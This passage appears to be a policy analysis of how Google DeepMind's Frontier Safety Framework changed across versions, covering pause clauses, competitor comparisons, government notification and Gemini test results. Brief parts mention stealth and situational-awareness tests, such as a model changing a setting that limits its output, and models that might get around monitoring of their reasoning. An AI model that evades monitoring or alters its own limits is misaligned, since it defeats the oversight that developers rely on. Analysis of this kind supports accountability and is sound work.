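Each revision therefore tightened at least one rule for Heron. The largest changes came in version 2.0, when Google introduced the safety case for every critical level and recommended a minimum level of security. The laboratories gained most from version 3.0, because someone must now judge the safeguards before the laboratories get access. But version 3.0 also lets Google argue that thirty known customers pose little risk and need only light safeguards.

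The table leaves out the response plan. Only version 2.0 required a governance body to approve this plan, which would have involved that body as soon as Heron crossed the alert threshold. Under the other versions, senior people might not have looked at Heron until its safeguards were finished and its launch was near.

### Flexible rules and outside checks

The old levels would have been a poor standard for outsiders to rely on. Google published no incident targets, called the deployment measures illustrative, and didn't specify which level each danger required. For example, it never required hardened workstations for a model that could help build weapons, so it could hardly have broken such a rule. Critics can still fairly say that the change removed useful detail.

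In 2024, Google had concrete security measures but didn't say when it would use them. Since 2025, it has said when it would want more security, but not exactly what that security must include. Google could combine the two in a rule such as "at the weapons level, no single employee can copy the weights". This would give outsiders a minimum to check, and Google could still add stricter measures for particular models.

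Google has a serious argument that nobody can choose the right safeguards for a model that doesn't exist yet. Version 3.1 says Google may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a tracked or critical level, because the threats will have changed by then. This is probably right about particular filters and monitoring tools, but it is less convincing about how much residual risk Google will accept. Google can decide how many deaths would be too many before it knows which jailbreaks will work.

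The reply also fits badly with the purpose of a framework. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google said such documents should set out plans for safeguards "in advance", but in version 3.0 it changed this to "proactive" plans. Stein-Perlman had complained in 2024 that Google put off deciding what its response would contain until after a model crossed a threshold, and Google now gives a reason for doing much the same.

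Gemini 4 Argon is an example of how the process can work in practice, because Google couldn't rule out that the model was approaching two critical levels. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) describes a staged release. Google first offered the model to a set of trusted cyber defenders. They and Google's internal teams were to receive a version without the cyber guardrails. Developers, businesses and the public would get the model later, after Google had strengthened the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons.

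The staged release is a sensible use of case-by-case judgement. A defender looking for flaws in hospital software needs help that a general safeguard would block, and a fixed rule for all models at the cyber level might have denied it. But it's unclear whether the rules require a safety case for such a release. Google requires one when a model has reached a critical level, and a model that may be approaching the level hasn't necessarily reached it. Google could remove the doubt by requiring a safety case whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached the level, as it already does in defining its stealth level.

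Google publishes more about its safeguards than the framework requires. Its safety report on Argon has sections on how much dangerous material the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, for both cyberattacks and weapons. Zvi wanted more detail on the safeguards, which Google kept vague to protect trade secrets. He also quotes the shorter model card, where Google says its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That statement seems to concern Google's ordinary safety policies, but it suggests that the company sets pass marks for some tests before a launch. Google could publish similar marks for severe risks without revealing to attackers how its filters work.

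## Pausing, recommending and depending on rivals

Google has become more specific about how it approves a model for release but less specific about what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready. For part of 2025, it also said that its use of the framework might depend on other companies.

Counting words is a poor way to track these changes. Version 3.1 is almost three times as long as version 1.0, so most verbs appear more often, and the glossary repeats rules from earlier pages. A count also combines different uses of the same verb. Google writes that models "may pose" severe risks and that a response plan "may involve" a pause, but only the second use shows how firmly Google has bound itself. Google still doesn't use the word "commit", which Stein-Perlman found missing from version 1.0, although some of the later rules are firmer.

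The table instead matches clauses on the same question and gives the verb that governs each. It counts "could" as "may" and a policy Google was only exploring as absent.

| Clause | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause work if safeguards aren't ready | Would (or take other steps) | May | Absent | Absent | Softened, then removed |
| Secure a dangerous model before developing it further | Would | May | Will, with exceptions | Will, with exceptions | Softened, then partly restored |
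| Keep a dangerous model from the public until safeguards are adequate | Would | Will | Will | Will | Strengthened |
| Reach a particular level of security | Absent | Recommend | Recommend | Recommend | Never promised |
| Make use of the framework depend on other developers | Absent | May | Absent | Absent | Softened, then restored |
| Lower security because of other companies' models | Absent | May | May | May | Softened |
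| Count other companies' models in favour of a release | Absent | Absent | May | May | Softened |
| Tell governments about an unmitigated danger | Absent | Aim | Aim | Aim | Added, but never promised |

In the three rows about other companies, "may" gives Google more freedom, so "absent" is the stricter entry.

### The missing pause

In version 1.0, Google said that if a model set off an alert before the right safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning evaluations. Google could therefore have responded to an alert with a better test instead of pausing. But it also said that these steps had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and that no model at a critical level went into use without appropriate safeguards.

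The rule on security was unusually strict because it applied before a model became dangerous. Suppose Heron manages eleven break-ins and improves by one and a half a month. It will reach the critical level of sixteen in about three months and ten days, but Google needs four months to finish upgrading its security. Under version 1.0, Google would have to stop training Heron for about three weeks or find another way to keep it below sixteen until the upgrade was ready. A more precise test would help only if it showed that sixteen was the wrong critical level or that Heron was improving more slowly than Google thought.

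Google softened this rule in version 2.0. If readily available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve" pausing deployment or further development. That wording also allows a plan with no pause. Google also stopped saying it would have appropriate security in place before a model reached a critical level. It did add that a pause would last "until adequate mitigations can be applied".

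Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not contain the words "on hold", "pause", "halt" or "suspend". Google still draws up a response plan after an alert, and says that most plans will centre on safeguards. For a model still far from the critical level, Google mentions more testing in version 3.0 and moving the alert threshold in version 3.1. Neither version forbids a pause, but the framework no longer includes a sentence that suggests one.

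### The conditions that replaced it

In version 3.0, Google introduced risk acceptance criteria, which are conditions for treating a model's risk as acceptable. For a model at one of the misuse levels, deployment safeguards must have reduced the risk of severe harm far enough, and the security of the model's weights must be adequate. Google applies the safeguards condition only to releases outside the company and explicitly exempts further development. The security condition has no such exemption, so on a natural reading Google should not keep training a model whose weights it can't protect.

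This is probably why METR credited version 3.0 with conditions for halting development, even though Google never mentions halting in it. But calling a risk unacceptable doesn't settle what to do with a model halfway through training. Google could stop, move the weights somewhere safer, or carry on while its engineers finish the upgrade. In version 1.0, Google at least named a pause as one option.

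The new condition also takes effect later, once an assessment shows that a model has reached a critical level. Google could therefore train Heron up to fifteen break-ins with the old security. At sixteen, Google would have to finish the upgrade, stop, or decide that the existing security was adequate after all.

In version 3.1, Google made it easier for itself to accept security below the recommended level. It could already do so if it "otherwise" judged that security adequate, for instance because it matched the security of similar models. Version 3.1 added that Google could base this judgement on "mitigations already in place". That is sensible if Heron has every recommended measure except a night shift of security staff, but the same words would also cover a much larger gap, and Google sets no limit on its size.

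Another exception covers open release, in which a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Google can accept lower security if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. It needs some such exception, because guarding weights that anyone can download is pointless. But Google doesn't say what would count as a benefit or who would weigh the benefits against the risks. An open release would still have to meet the condition on safeguards, which would be difficult for a model at a critical level because users could remove the safeguards.

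Google tightened the criteria when it deleted "for example" in version 3.1. Until then, it could have accepted a model on different grounds, such as a customer's urgent need, without contradicting its own criteria. On a strict reading, other grounds might still be enough, because the criteria say "if" and not "only if". Google closes that gap for outside releases, which take place "only after" approval, but has no equivalent rule for further training.

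The condition on safeguards remains close to circular. Google accepts the risk of releasing a model if it judges that safeguards have reduced that risk to an acceptable level. The list of factors it may consider makes the condition somewhat more specific, but an outsider can't tell from the criteria which models Google would refuse to release.

If a model fails, the approval step in effect pauses its release, whatever Google calls it. This is firmer than version 1.0, which didn't require any particular person or group to approve a release. Google has become slightly more modest about how well the step works. In version 3.0, it believed the process would let it "reliably prevent" the release of models with unacceptable risks, and version 3.1 drops the word "reliably". The rule is the same, and the newer claim may just be more realistic.

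### Two weeks with Argon

Google has held back a model, Gemini 4 Argon, since it removed the pause from its framework. On 30 September 2026, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would withhold Argon from the public for now. Google opened it to everyone a couple of weeks later, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*.

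Google's engineers were already using Argon by the time of the restricted launch. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* mentions debugging, moving large codebases, and a demonstration in which a team of Argon agents found memory savings across Google's data centres. Google delayed the public release of a model that might be approaching critical levels for misuse but kept using it internally, which fits the current framework well.

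The delay is decent evidence that Google will postpone a launch even when the framework doesn't require it to. It is much weaker evidence that Google would stop training a model, or keep a finished one off the market for a year while competitors sold theirs. Two weeks of extra work on guardrails is close to an ordinary product delay. It's also unclear whether Google would have waited longer if the guardrails had still been weak in mid-October.

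Zvi thinks the three leading laboratories' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but adds that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Both points seem right for Argon. Nobody could have predicted from version 3.1 whether Google would hold the model for two weeks, six months or not at all. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also faults the whole industry for vague commitments, which make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. It also suggests that firmer policies are feasible, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

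### Whom Google is advising

In version 2.0, Google called the framework its "recommended approach" to severe risks and described some of the safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively". When Google DeepMind announced that version, it likewise described the security levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply".

This is odd in one company's safety policy, because a recommendation to AI companies in general doesn't tell readers whether Google itself will follow it. Google partly addresses this by saying that its own security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels. That may well be true, but Google could usually exceed those levels and still fall below them on the model where security matters most.

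In version 3.0, Google removed the sentence about recommendations for the industry and shortened "recommended approach" to "approach". It kept the verb "recommend" for the security levels, but its duty to meet them became firmer because the new acceptance criteria refer to them. In version 2.0, the framework attached no consequence to falling short of a recommended level. Since version 3.0, Google has had to reach the level or find the security adequate on some other ground before it treats the model's risk as acceptable.

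The result resembles the "comply or explain" rules that some countries use for company boards, except that Google doesn't promise to explain itself to outsiders. If it decided that Heron needed less than the recommended security, the public might not hear about the decision or the reasons for it.

The recommendation for models that could fully automate AI research is weaker still, because Google makes it only alongside the rest of the industry. Google doesn't say how well it would protect such a model if other companies refused to join in. A fallback would help, such as a promise to apply the next level down whatever other companies did.

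### What other companies do

Google's broadest conditional clause appeared only in version 2.0. Google claimed that "certain mitigations" lose much of their value to society unless everyone applies them. It then drew a much wider conclusion, that its adoption of "the protocols described in this Framework" might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Those protocols include testing, and knowing whether Heron could help someone build a weapon is valuable even if no other company tests anything. The claim about mitigations therefore can't justify making the tests conditional. Google also didn't say how many companies would have to adopt similar protocols, or whether a single holdout would free it from following its own.

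Version 1.0, published in 2024, had no clause saying that Google's adoption of the safeguards may depend on the rest of the industry adopting them. Google later added one, then removed it seven and a half months later in version 3.0. It still says that the safeguards are most effective when the whole industry adopts them.

Google kept narrower clauses. In version 2.0, it said it might adjust the recommended security if a model had similar capabilities to models already in wide use that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to" severe risks. In version 3.0, it changed the comparison to publicly available models with "weaker security applied".

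These tests are quite different. Suppose a rival's model is as good at break-ins as Heron, and criminals have already used it to shut down several hospitals. Under version 2.0, those attacks would have ruled out the comparison. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google can make the comparison as long as the rival guards its weights less well than the recommended level would require. The old test could miss dangerous new models, because a model released last month has usually not had time to cause demonstrable harm. But it did require Google to consider whether the capability had turned out to be dangerous, while Google now has to consider only whether a thief could get the capability more easily elsewhere.

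The new test is also hard to apply. Google can use a competitor's model to see how often it refuses dangerous requests, but it can't inspect the competitor's data centres or the logs of who has accessed the weights. The framework doesn't say how Google would establish that a competitor's security is weaker.

Version 3.0 added the comparison with other companies' models to release decisions, as one of the factors approvers can consider for misuse risks. Google left it out of release decisions about models that speed up or automate AI research, but kept it in decisions about how to secure them. Google can therefore still give weaker protection to the models whose theft worries it most because other companies' models have weaker protection.

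### The value of acting alone

The case for conditional clauses rests on marginal risk, the risk that a decision adds to what would exist anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose Google and one rival each have an equally dangerous model. Attackers have a 20% chance of stealing Google's and a 50% chance of stealing the rival's, and better security would cut either chance to 2%. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − (1 − g)(1 − r), where g is the chance for Google's model and r is the chance for the rival's.

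| Who improves security | Google | Rival | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Google only | 2% | 50% | 51% |
| Rival only | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Both | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Google cuts the risk of its own model being stolen by 18 percentage points, but cuts society's risk of any theft by only 9, because half the time the rival loses its model anyway. With four such rivals, Google's effort would cut society's risk by about one point. If a rival had published its weights, it would not cut that risk at all. This is what Google means when it says its recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. The table also shows why Google wants the whole field to act, since improvements by both companies cut society's risk from 60% to 4%.

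The calculation leaves out two opposing effects. Thieves who fail at Google may try harder at the rival, which makes Google's security worth less. But a second theft can do extra harm if it gives another group the capability, which makes Google's security worth more.

A reduced benefit can still be large. If a theft would cause $100 billion of damage on average, cutting its probability by 9 percentage points is worth $9 billion, which would pay for a great deal of security. The argument therefore supports weighing a safeguard's cost against its smaller benefit, but not dropping the safeguard as soon as a weaker competitor appears. Google doesn't clearly distinguish the two in its text.

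The same reasoning applies to releases. If anyone can already buy a model that will plan a cyberattack on request, attackers gain little from Heron. Holding Heron back could do harm, because honest customers would go to the less careful company, which would then have more money to build its next model. A fixed rule that ignored competitors would sometimes make Google withhold useful products while preventing almost no attacks.

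### When everyone compares

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it. Suppose five companies have safeguards that fail on 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 2% of dangerous requests. If people who want to misuse a model are spread evenly among them, the average failure rate is 0.6%. Each of the four more careful companies then reasons that its release adds little risk as long as its safeguards are better than the worst on the market, and lets its failure rate rise to just under 2%. The average more than triples, although each of the four can still truthfully say that a competitor is worse.

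Google's wording does limit the damage, because it compares a model with others whose safeguards are less effective than its own, or whose security is no better. A company that followed these rules wouldn't fall below its least careful competitor, but it would slowly drift down towards that competitor's standards, which is dangerous if they are very low.

How much this matters depends on whether people who want to misuse a model look for the one with the weakest safeguards. If they all find it, they are already using the model that fails 2% of the time, and the other four companies' safeguards achieve nothing. If they mostly use whichever assistant is on their phone, each company's safeguards have their full effect. The marginal risk argument is therefore stronger for skilled attackers, such as a patient criminal gang that probably does compare models, than for amateurs, such as an angry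 teenager who may not. But Google's weapons level covers people with low to medium resources, some of whom are surely amateurs.

The first company to reach a critical level also has no rival to compare itself with, so the clauses mainly help companies that are catching up or level with their rivals. Hindustan Times reports that Argon tied with two competing models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, at 68% on a test of fixing security flaws. Fixing flaws isn't the same as exploiting them, but a company could use results like these to argue that a release adds little. There is no sign that Google relied on such an argument for Argon, though the framework would not require it to tell the public if it had.

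Anthropic and OpenAI also have clauses about competitors, so Google could lower a safeguard because of one of them, and that company could later lower its own because of Google. Google does not say that it would restore a safeguard if the competitor improved. It says only that it "may" update its assessments after release.

Google could keep most of what is right in the marginal risk argument by publishing a minimum standard that no comparison with competitors could lower. It could also announce each time it relied on such a comparison. Lawmakers would then know that a weak competitor was lowering standards for everyone else, which is the problem that Google's argument about collective action describes. As things stand, Google can respond to that problem by lowering its own standards without announcing it.

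### Telling governments

A government that knew about a dangerous model could prepare its defences, or press other companies to improve theirs. Google's policy on telling governments about such models has barely changed since version 2.0. Google was exploring the idea in 2024 and made it an aim in version 2.0, but only for models at a critical level that pose an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

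The word "unmitigated" weakens the aim considerably. Google shouldn't release a model whose risk it regards as unmitigated, so the clause mainly concerns models still inside the company, stolen weights, and safeguards that fail after a launch. Those cases are important, but if Google believes its safeguards work, it has no stated aim of telling any government that the underlying model could help kill thousands of people. A government might want to check for itself whether the safeguards work. In 2024 Google was at least considering sharing its safeguard plans and how well they worked in some cases.

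Even where the clause applies, Google decides whether sharing would help and what to share. The information "may" include the model's characteristics, test results and safeguard plans, subject to confidentiality. In version 2.0, Google would share it where this would help "the development of safe AI", and since version 3.0, where it would help the "safety of frontier AI". The newer phrase better fits an emergency such as a theft, when the concern is no longer development.

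Google had promised more than this at the Seoul summit. According to Fortune, companies pledged to share details of their safety work that they kept from the public with their home governments, in Google's case the United States. That promise didn't depend on a model posing an unmitigated risk. Either of Google's two 2025 revisions to the framework would have been a natural place to repeat it.

Google has also done more than the framework commits it to do. It had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Safety Institute for testing, and in September 2026 it said that it was taking part in the American government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Argon had not yet launched publicly, so officials could in principle have raised a concern while Google had time to act on it. Google could make this a rule by changing "aim" to "will" in the framework and removing "unmitigated",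 so that a government would hear about every model at a critical level before the public could use it.

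## The aim to implement the framework by early 2025

Version 1.0 of the framework contained one date that outsiders could hold Google to. Google DeepMind wrote in two places that it aimed to have the framework "implemented by early 2025", which it expected to be well before the risks arose. In the announcement published the same day, Dragan and colleagues wrote "fully implemented" instead. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported more loosely that Google planned to start implementing its auditing tools by 2025.

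These wordings set very different standards. Running a single cyber test on Heron by March 2025 would have counted as starting to implement the framework, but hardly as implementing it fully. Google also called version 1.0 a pilot and described the date as an aim, so it could have missed the date without breaking a promise.

Full implementation was probably a bigger job at Google than at a smaller company. Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Google uses its most capable models in many places, not just in one chatbot and one service for developers. They said this affected how Google implemented the framework and planned its safeguards.

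### What the companies agreed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google published version 1.0, Google and 15 other companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced the agreement. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

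Google had already published one, but the companies also agreed on what they would set out. According to the text in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), this included:

- thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, with examples and an explanation of how the company chose them;
- how the company will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights;
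- what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and a commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risks below the threshold;
- how outsiders take part, if at all, in assessing the risks and the framework.

The text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't specify who should be able to. Companies also agreed to assign responsibilities and resources, and to give public reasons for any change to their approach.

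The Seoul deadline was for publishing a framework, while Google's own aim was to implement one. But the companies also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments, except where details would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Outside those exceptions, outsiders had good reason to expect evidence of implementation from Google as well as the framework itself. Britain's AI Security Institute called the pledge to produce frameworks laudable but "only the first step".

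Google released version 2.0 the week before the French summit, as Semafor noted. It came closer than version 1.0 to the companies' agreement about safeguards and responsibilities, because Google now recommended security levels and named the councils that might review its plans. But it moved further from their agreement not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't contain, because Google DeepMind wrote that a response plan "may involve" a pause. In its March 2025 count, METR still credited version 2.0 with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

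The Seoul text also answers the sarcastic question from the commenter on version 2.0. It has no exception for companies whose rivals do less.

### What Google had published by spring 2025

To implement version 1.0, Google needed tests for its thresholds, a schedule for running them, and a way to respond when a model reached an alert threshold. A working framework also needs safeguards matched to each danger and someone to review the decisions, but Google hadn't settled either of these in 2024.

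Google's record was best on testing. By August 2024 it had published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, and Shah and colleagues took pride in "currently setting the bar on transparency" about its tests and its implementation of the framework. Google did not keep that lead, and in April 2025 Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) cited Woodside, an outside expert, who pointed out that Google's last report on such tests dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced in February 2024.

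Published tests also don't show that Google had a test for every threshold. Version 1.0 had seven thresholds, and testing whether a model can help an expert invent a pathogen is very different from testing whether it can rent servers and copy itself. In May 2024 Google wrote that it "will define" its early warning evaluations, each with a specific pass condition, and it still used the words "will define" in version 2.0. Google may have carried the sentence over, so the wording doesn't show whether the tests were ready.

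Google published even less about its schedule. If it fine-tuned its models continuously after June 2024, the three-month interval called for about two more rounds of tests before version 2.0 came out. Google may well have run them without publishing the results, since its aim covered only how often it tested, but outsiders could not tell without dates.

Response plans are harder to assess because Google needed one only if a model reached an alert threshold. Google had published no plan by spring 2025, which is what one would expect if no model had reached a threshold. It could still have shown that it was prepared. In version 2.0 it gave examples of the bodies that would approve a plan, but did not say who would write it or how quickly. If Heron had set off an alert, an outsider could not have known when Google's plan was due.

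In February 2025, Google recommended a security level for each misuse threshold, which supplied much of the missing link between dangers and safeguards. Recommending these levels didn't mean Google had reached them. It didn't need the strongest security until a model became dangerous enough, but it said such security would take time to build, so its progress by early 2025 mattered even if no model had yet reached a critical level.

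As for review, the documents for Gemini 2.0 give some evidence of what one of Google's councils did.

### The evidence from Gemini 2.0

Google came closest to announcing that it had met its aim in Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which said the company had "implemented the Framework in our safety and governance processes" for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. This is narrower than "fully implemented" because it covers how Google evaluates its models, but not how well it protects their weights or whether its products have the right safeguards. The announcement doesn't mention the early-2025 aim.

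Ten weeks later, Google published the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), a six-page document about one model in that series. It lists evaluations under the framework among the checks Google made before release, but doesn't give their results, name the dangers Google tested for, or show how close the model came to any threshold.

Google's card doesn't show whether the model could help with a cyberattack, though it includes many other results. It gives the model's scores on 13 benchmarks and compares the model with an older one on five ordinary safety measures, including one for images on which the new model did slightly worse. It also includes a warning that the model sometimes refuses harmless questions such as "Do I sound Italian?"

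The card contains more about governance. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, one of the three councils named in version 2.0, gave guidance during development and made the release decisions. It reviewed results from "assurance evaluations", which people outside the model's development team run. The card lists these separately from the framework evaluations, and doesn't mention the council seeing results from the framework evaluations. It probably did, since severe risks are an obvious thing to ask about before a release.

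It is also unclear which thresholds Google used. In February, Google described its work on Gemini 2.0 as contributing to version 2.0 of the framework, which suggests that it had used version 1.0 for that work. But the model card links to version 2.0 of the framework.

Google's statement is probably true. Its safety team had already tested several earlier models, and the card confirms that framework evaluations of Gemini 2.0 Flash took place. But in the spring of 2025 outsiders had to take Google's word for what those evaluations found. Google promised in the card to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", and a day later its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that one was coming soon. A longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in late June, according to Nolan.

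### A new version at the deadline

Google aimed to implement "this initial framework", meaning version 1.0, by early 2025, but it replaced that version on 4 February 2025. The new version removed the testing interval, the deployment levels and the autonomy threshold, among other things. Google had published too little for outsiders to check how far it had implemented the removed parts.

Suppose Google had tested Heron only once between May 2024 and January 2025, while fine-tuning it throughout. Google would clearly have failed to implement its three-month testing interval by the end of March if the interval had not been dropped on 4 February.

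Version 2.0 sets no date for its own implementation and includes no account of how often Google tested its models during the trial or what went wrong. The changes may still have an innocent explanation, since a pilot is meant to be revised and the French summit was a natural occasion for a new version. Perhaps effective compute was too awkward a measure, or the deployment levels didn't suit Google's products. If the trial taught Google that, a paragraph about the testing would have been useful to other companies writing their first frameworks.

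The improvements in version 2.0 are also hard to count towards the aim, because Google published them only in February. It can't have spent the previous eight months implementing them, unless version 2.0 partly described what its teams were already doing.

### What became of the future work

Version 1.0 ended with a list of issues that Google aimed to address in later versions. The table shows what happened to each.

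| Item in the 2024 list | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Added in 2.0 |
| Misaligned AI | Added in 2.0 as an exploratory section; since 3.1, a tracked level for stealth and a place in the AI research levels |
| Plans matching thresholds to safeguards | Security levels matched in 2.0; deployment levels replaced by one process |
| More precise risk modelling | Thresholds reworded in 2.0 and 3.0; still on the list in 2.0 |
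| Forecasts of when models will reach the thresholds | None in 2.0, which also dropped the item from the list |
| Better elicitation | Still on the list in 2.0; more detail on methods in 3.1 |
| Higher critical levels | None in 3.1, where every critical level is a "level 1" |
| Alerting outside bodies | An aim since 2.0, but only for an unmitigated danger |
| Involving independent third parties | Optional in every later version |

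Google made its clearest progress by adding the risks it had said it might include in the framework. It also did the security work, which was the most urgent part of the work on safeguards because a security upgrade can take longer than a new filter. It made the least progress on the items involving outside parties.

The loss of the forecasts is a pity because they would have helped Google decide when to start preparing. If Google expected Heron to reach the cyber level in 18 months and needed 12 months to upgrade its security, it would have to start within six months. Google already had some material for forecasts, since in 2024 Dragan and colleagues mentioned a paper by Google's safety researchers that included expert forecasters' predictions about future capabilities. Outsiders could also have used published forecasts to see whether Google's preparations were on time, although such forecasts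 can be embarrassingly wrong.

In version 2.0, Google added two items of its own to the list: how to handle a model that can get around monitoring of its reasoning, and how to keep safety measures and social institutions working if AI research speeds up sharply. Google has made progress on the first, but mostly outside the framework. Shah and Farquhar describe a published "AI Control Roadmap" on how Google might keep control of models whose reasoning it can no longer read, and monitoring systems that Google has built into agents it uses internally. Version 3.1 dropped the critical level that this research was meant to address. The framework therefore understates Google's work on the problem, but Google hasn't bound itself to continue that work.

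### What a full account would have needed

Google could have shown in a few pages how far it had implemented version 1.0. For each of the seven thresholds, it could have named the tests, the alert threshold, the dates and the results. Heron's entry for cyberattacks might have read:

- Tested on 3 June, 2 September and 2 December 2024.
- Completed four, six and seven of the twenty break-ins; the alert threshold is ten.
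- No response plan needed.
- Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results on 9 December.

None of this would help anyone break into a computer. The account would also have needed to say how much effective compute grew between rounds. Google could have stated what security level it had reached for the model weights and whether an outside expert had checked it. A list of the products covered would have shown whether "fully" was accurate. For each part of the framework it was about to drop, Google could have said whether it had ever used that part and why it was dropping it.

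Google had good reason to keep some details private, such as the exact gaps in its security, and the Seoul text allows this. But Google has since shown that it can give a fuller account. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* is a separate document about one model's severe risks, organised by type of danger, whereas the Gemini 2.0 Flash model card covered its framework evaluations in a single list item.

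## Revision dates and Gemini test results

On 1 August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Fifty-two days later, it published version 3.0 of the framework, which redefined the critical level for those weapons. In November, it reported that its next main model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached the alert threshold under the new version. This sequence is consistent with Google wanting to get rid of an awkward result, but also with it having found its first test too crude.

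### Results from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 4

The table covers Google's main models since Gemini 2.0, but not later models in the faster, cheaper Flash line. Most of the dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists when Google published or last updated each card.

| Model | Version applied | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | AI research | Stealth and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
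| 2.0 Flash (card: 15 April 2025) | 1.0 or 2.0 | No result in the card | No result in the card | No result in the card | No result in the card |
| 2.5 Pro (launched late March 2025) | 2.0 | Alert reached | Critical level not reached | Critical levels not reached | Critical levels not reached |
| 2.5 Deep Think (1 August 2025) | 2.0 | Alert reached; 4 of 12 hard tasks | Alert reached; critical level not ruled out | Below alert; score 0.96 | 3 of 11 awareness tests, 1 of 4 stealth tests |
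| 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 3.0 | Alert reached; 11 of 12 hard tasks, 0 of 13 new tasks | Below alert | Below alert; score 1.04 | 3 of 11 awareness tests, 1 of 4 stealth tests |
| 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 3.0 | Alert reached | Below alert | Below alert; score 1.27 | Below alert |
| 4 Argon (announced 30 September 2026) | 3.1 | May be approaching the critical level | May be approaching the critical level (biological) | No significant end-to-end acceleration | May be approaching the tracked level |

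Google sets the hard cyber tasks at the level of an experienced professional. The AI research score comes from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human-written solution. The awareness tests check whether a model can work out facts about its own situation. In one, the model has to detect and change a setting that limits how much it can write.

Both 2025 alerts came before version 3.0. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert, and Deep Think still reached it. The AI Agent Index, an online catalogue hosted by MIT, lists Google's conclusion that 2.5 Pro had crossed no critical level for cyberattacks, AI research or deceptive alignment. Google had launched 2.5 Pro without a safety report, as Fortune noted at the time, so its first users could not have read about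 an alert.

The scores are only roughly comparable. In August Google reported that Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard cyber tasks, but in November it reported 6 of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools and more steps per attempt, and warned against a strict comparison with older models. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's jump to 11 may therefore come from better testing. The model solved two of the 11 by an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

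Gemini's scores on AI research rose past the human reference without setting off an alert. The most striking result in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) came from a task to speed up a training script that took 300 seconds. The human solution cut the time to 94 seconds, and the model cut it to 47. Google doesn't publish its alert threshold for AI research, so a reader can't tell how far the model's score of 1.27 is from the threshold, or whether the threshold changed when Google reworded the critical levels in version 3.0.

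Google added manipulation tests with version 3.0 of the framework. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recruited 610 people online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot, while others read flashcards with the usual arguments. On the measure of belief change where the model did best, its odds of changing a participant's beliefs were 3.6 times those of the flashcards. For example, if a fifth of the flashcard readers had changed their minds, almost half of the people who talked to the model would have done so. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same, and Google placed both models below the alert threshold.

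### No model declared at a critical or tracked level

Google has not declared any model in the table to be at a critical or tracked level. Deep Think came closest. When Google DeepMind launched the model, it said it needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons. By November Google had decided that it hadn't.

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that Google's models had still not reached the critical threshold. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported her saying that Google would not launch a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate mitigations. The article also says that Google treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as "low-risk" restricted releases. Version 3.1 exempts this category from full assessment, so Google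 had begun to use the category within three months of publishing that version.

Argon's results are harder to interpret. In the summary that Zvi quotes, Google can't rule out that Argon is "approaching" the tracked level for stealth and the two critical levels in the table. For cyberattacks, the same wording would have fitted 2.5 Pro, which in 2025 set off the alert that means a model may be approaching the critical level. This is odd because Google clearly regards Argon as more dangerous than 2.5 Pro.

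The statement about stealth is even less clear. Google says it can't rule out that Argon is approaching the tracked level, but it has no alert threshold for tracked levels, so a model that is "approaching" one has no defined status. The level also depends on what Google can't rule out, because it covers models that Google can't rule out as a threat to human control.

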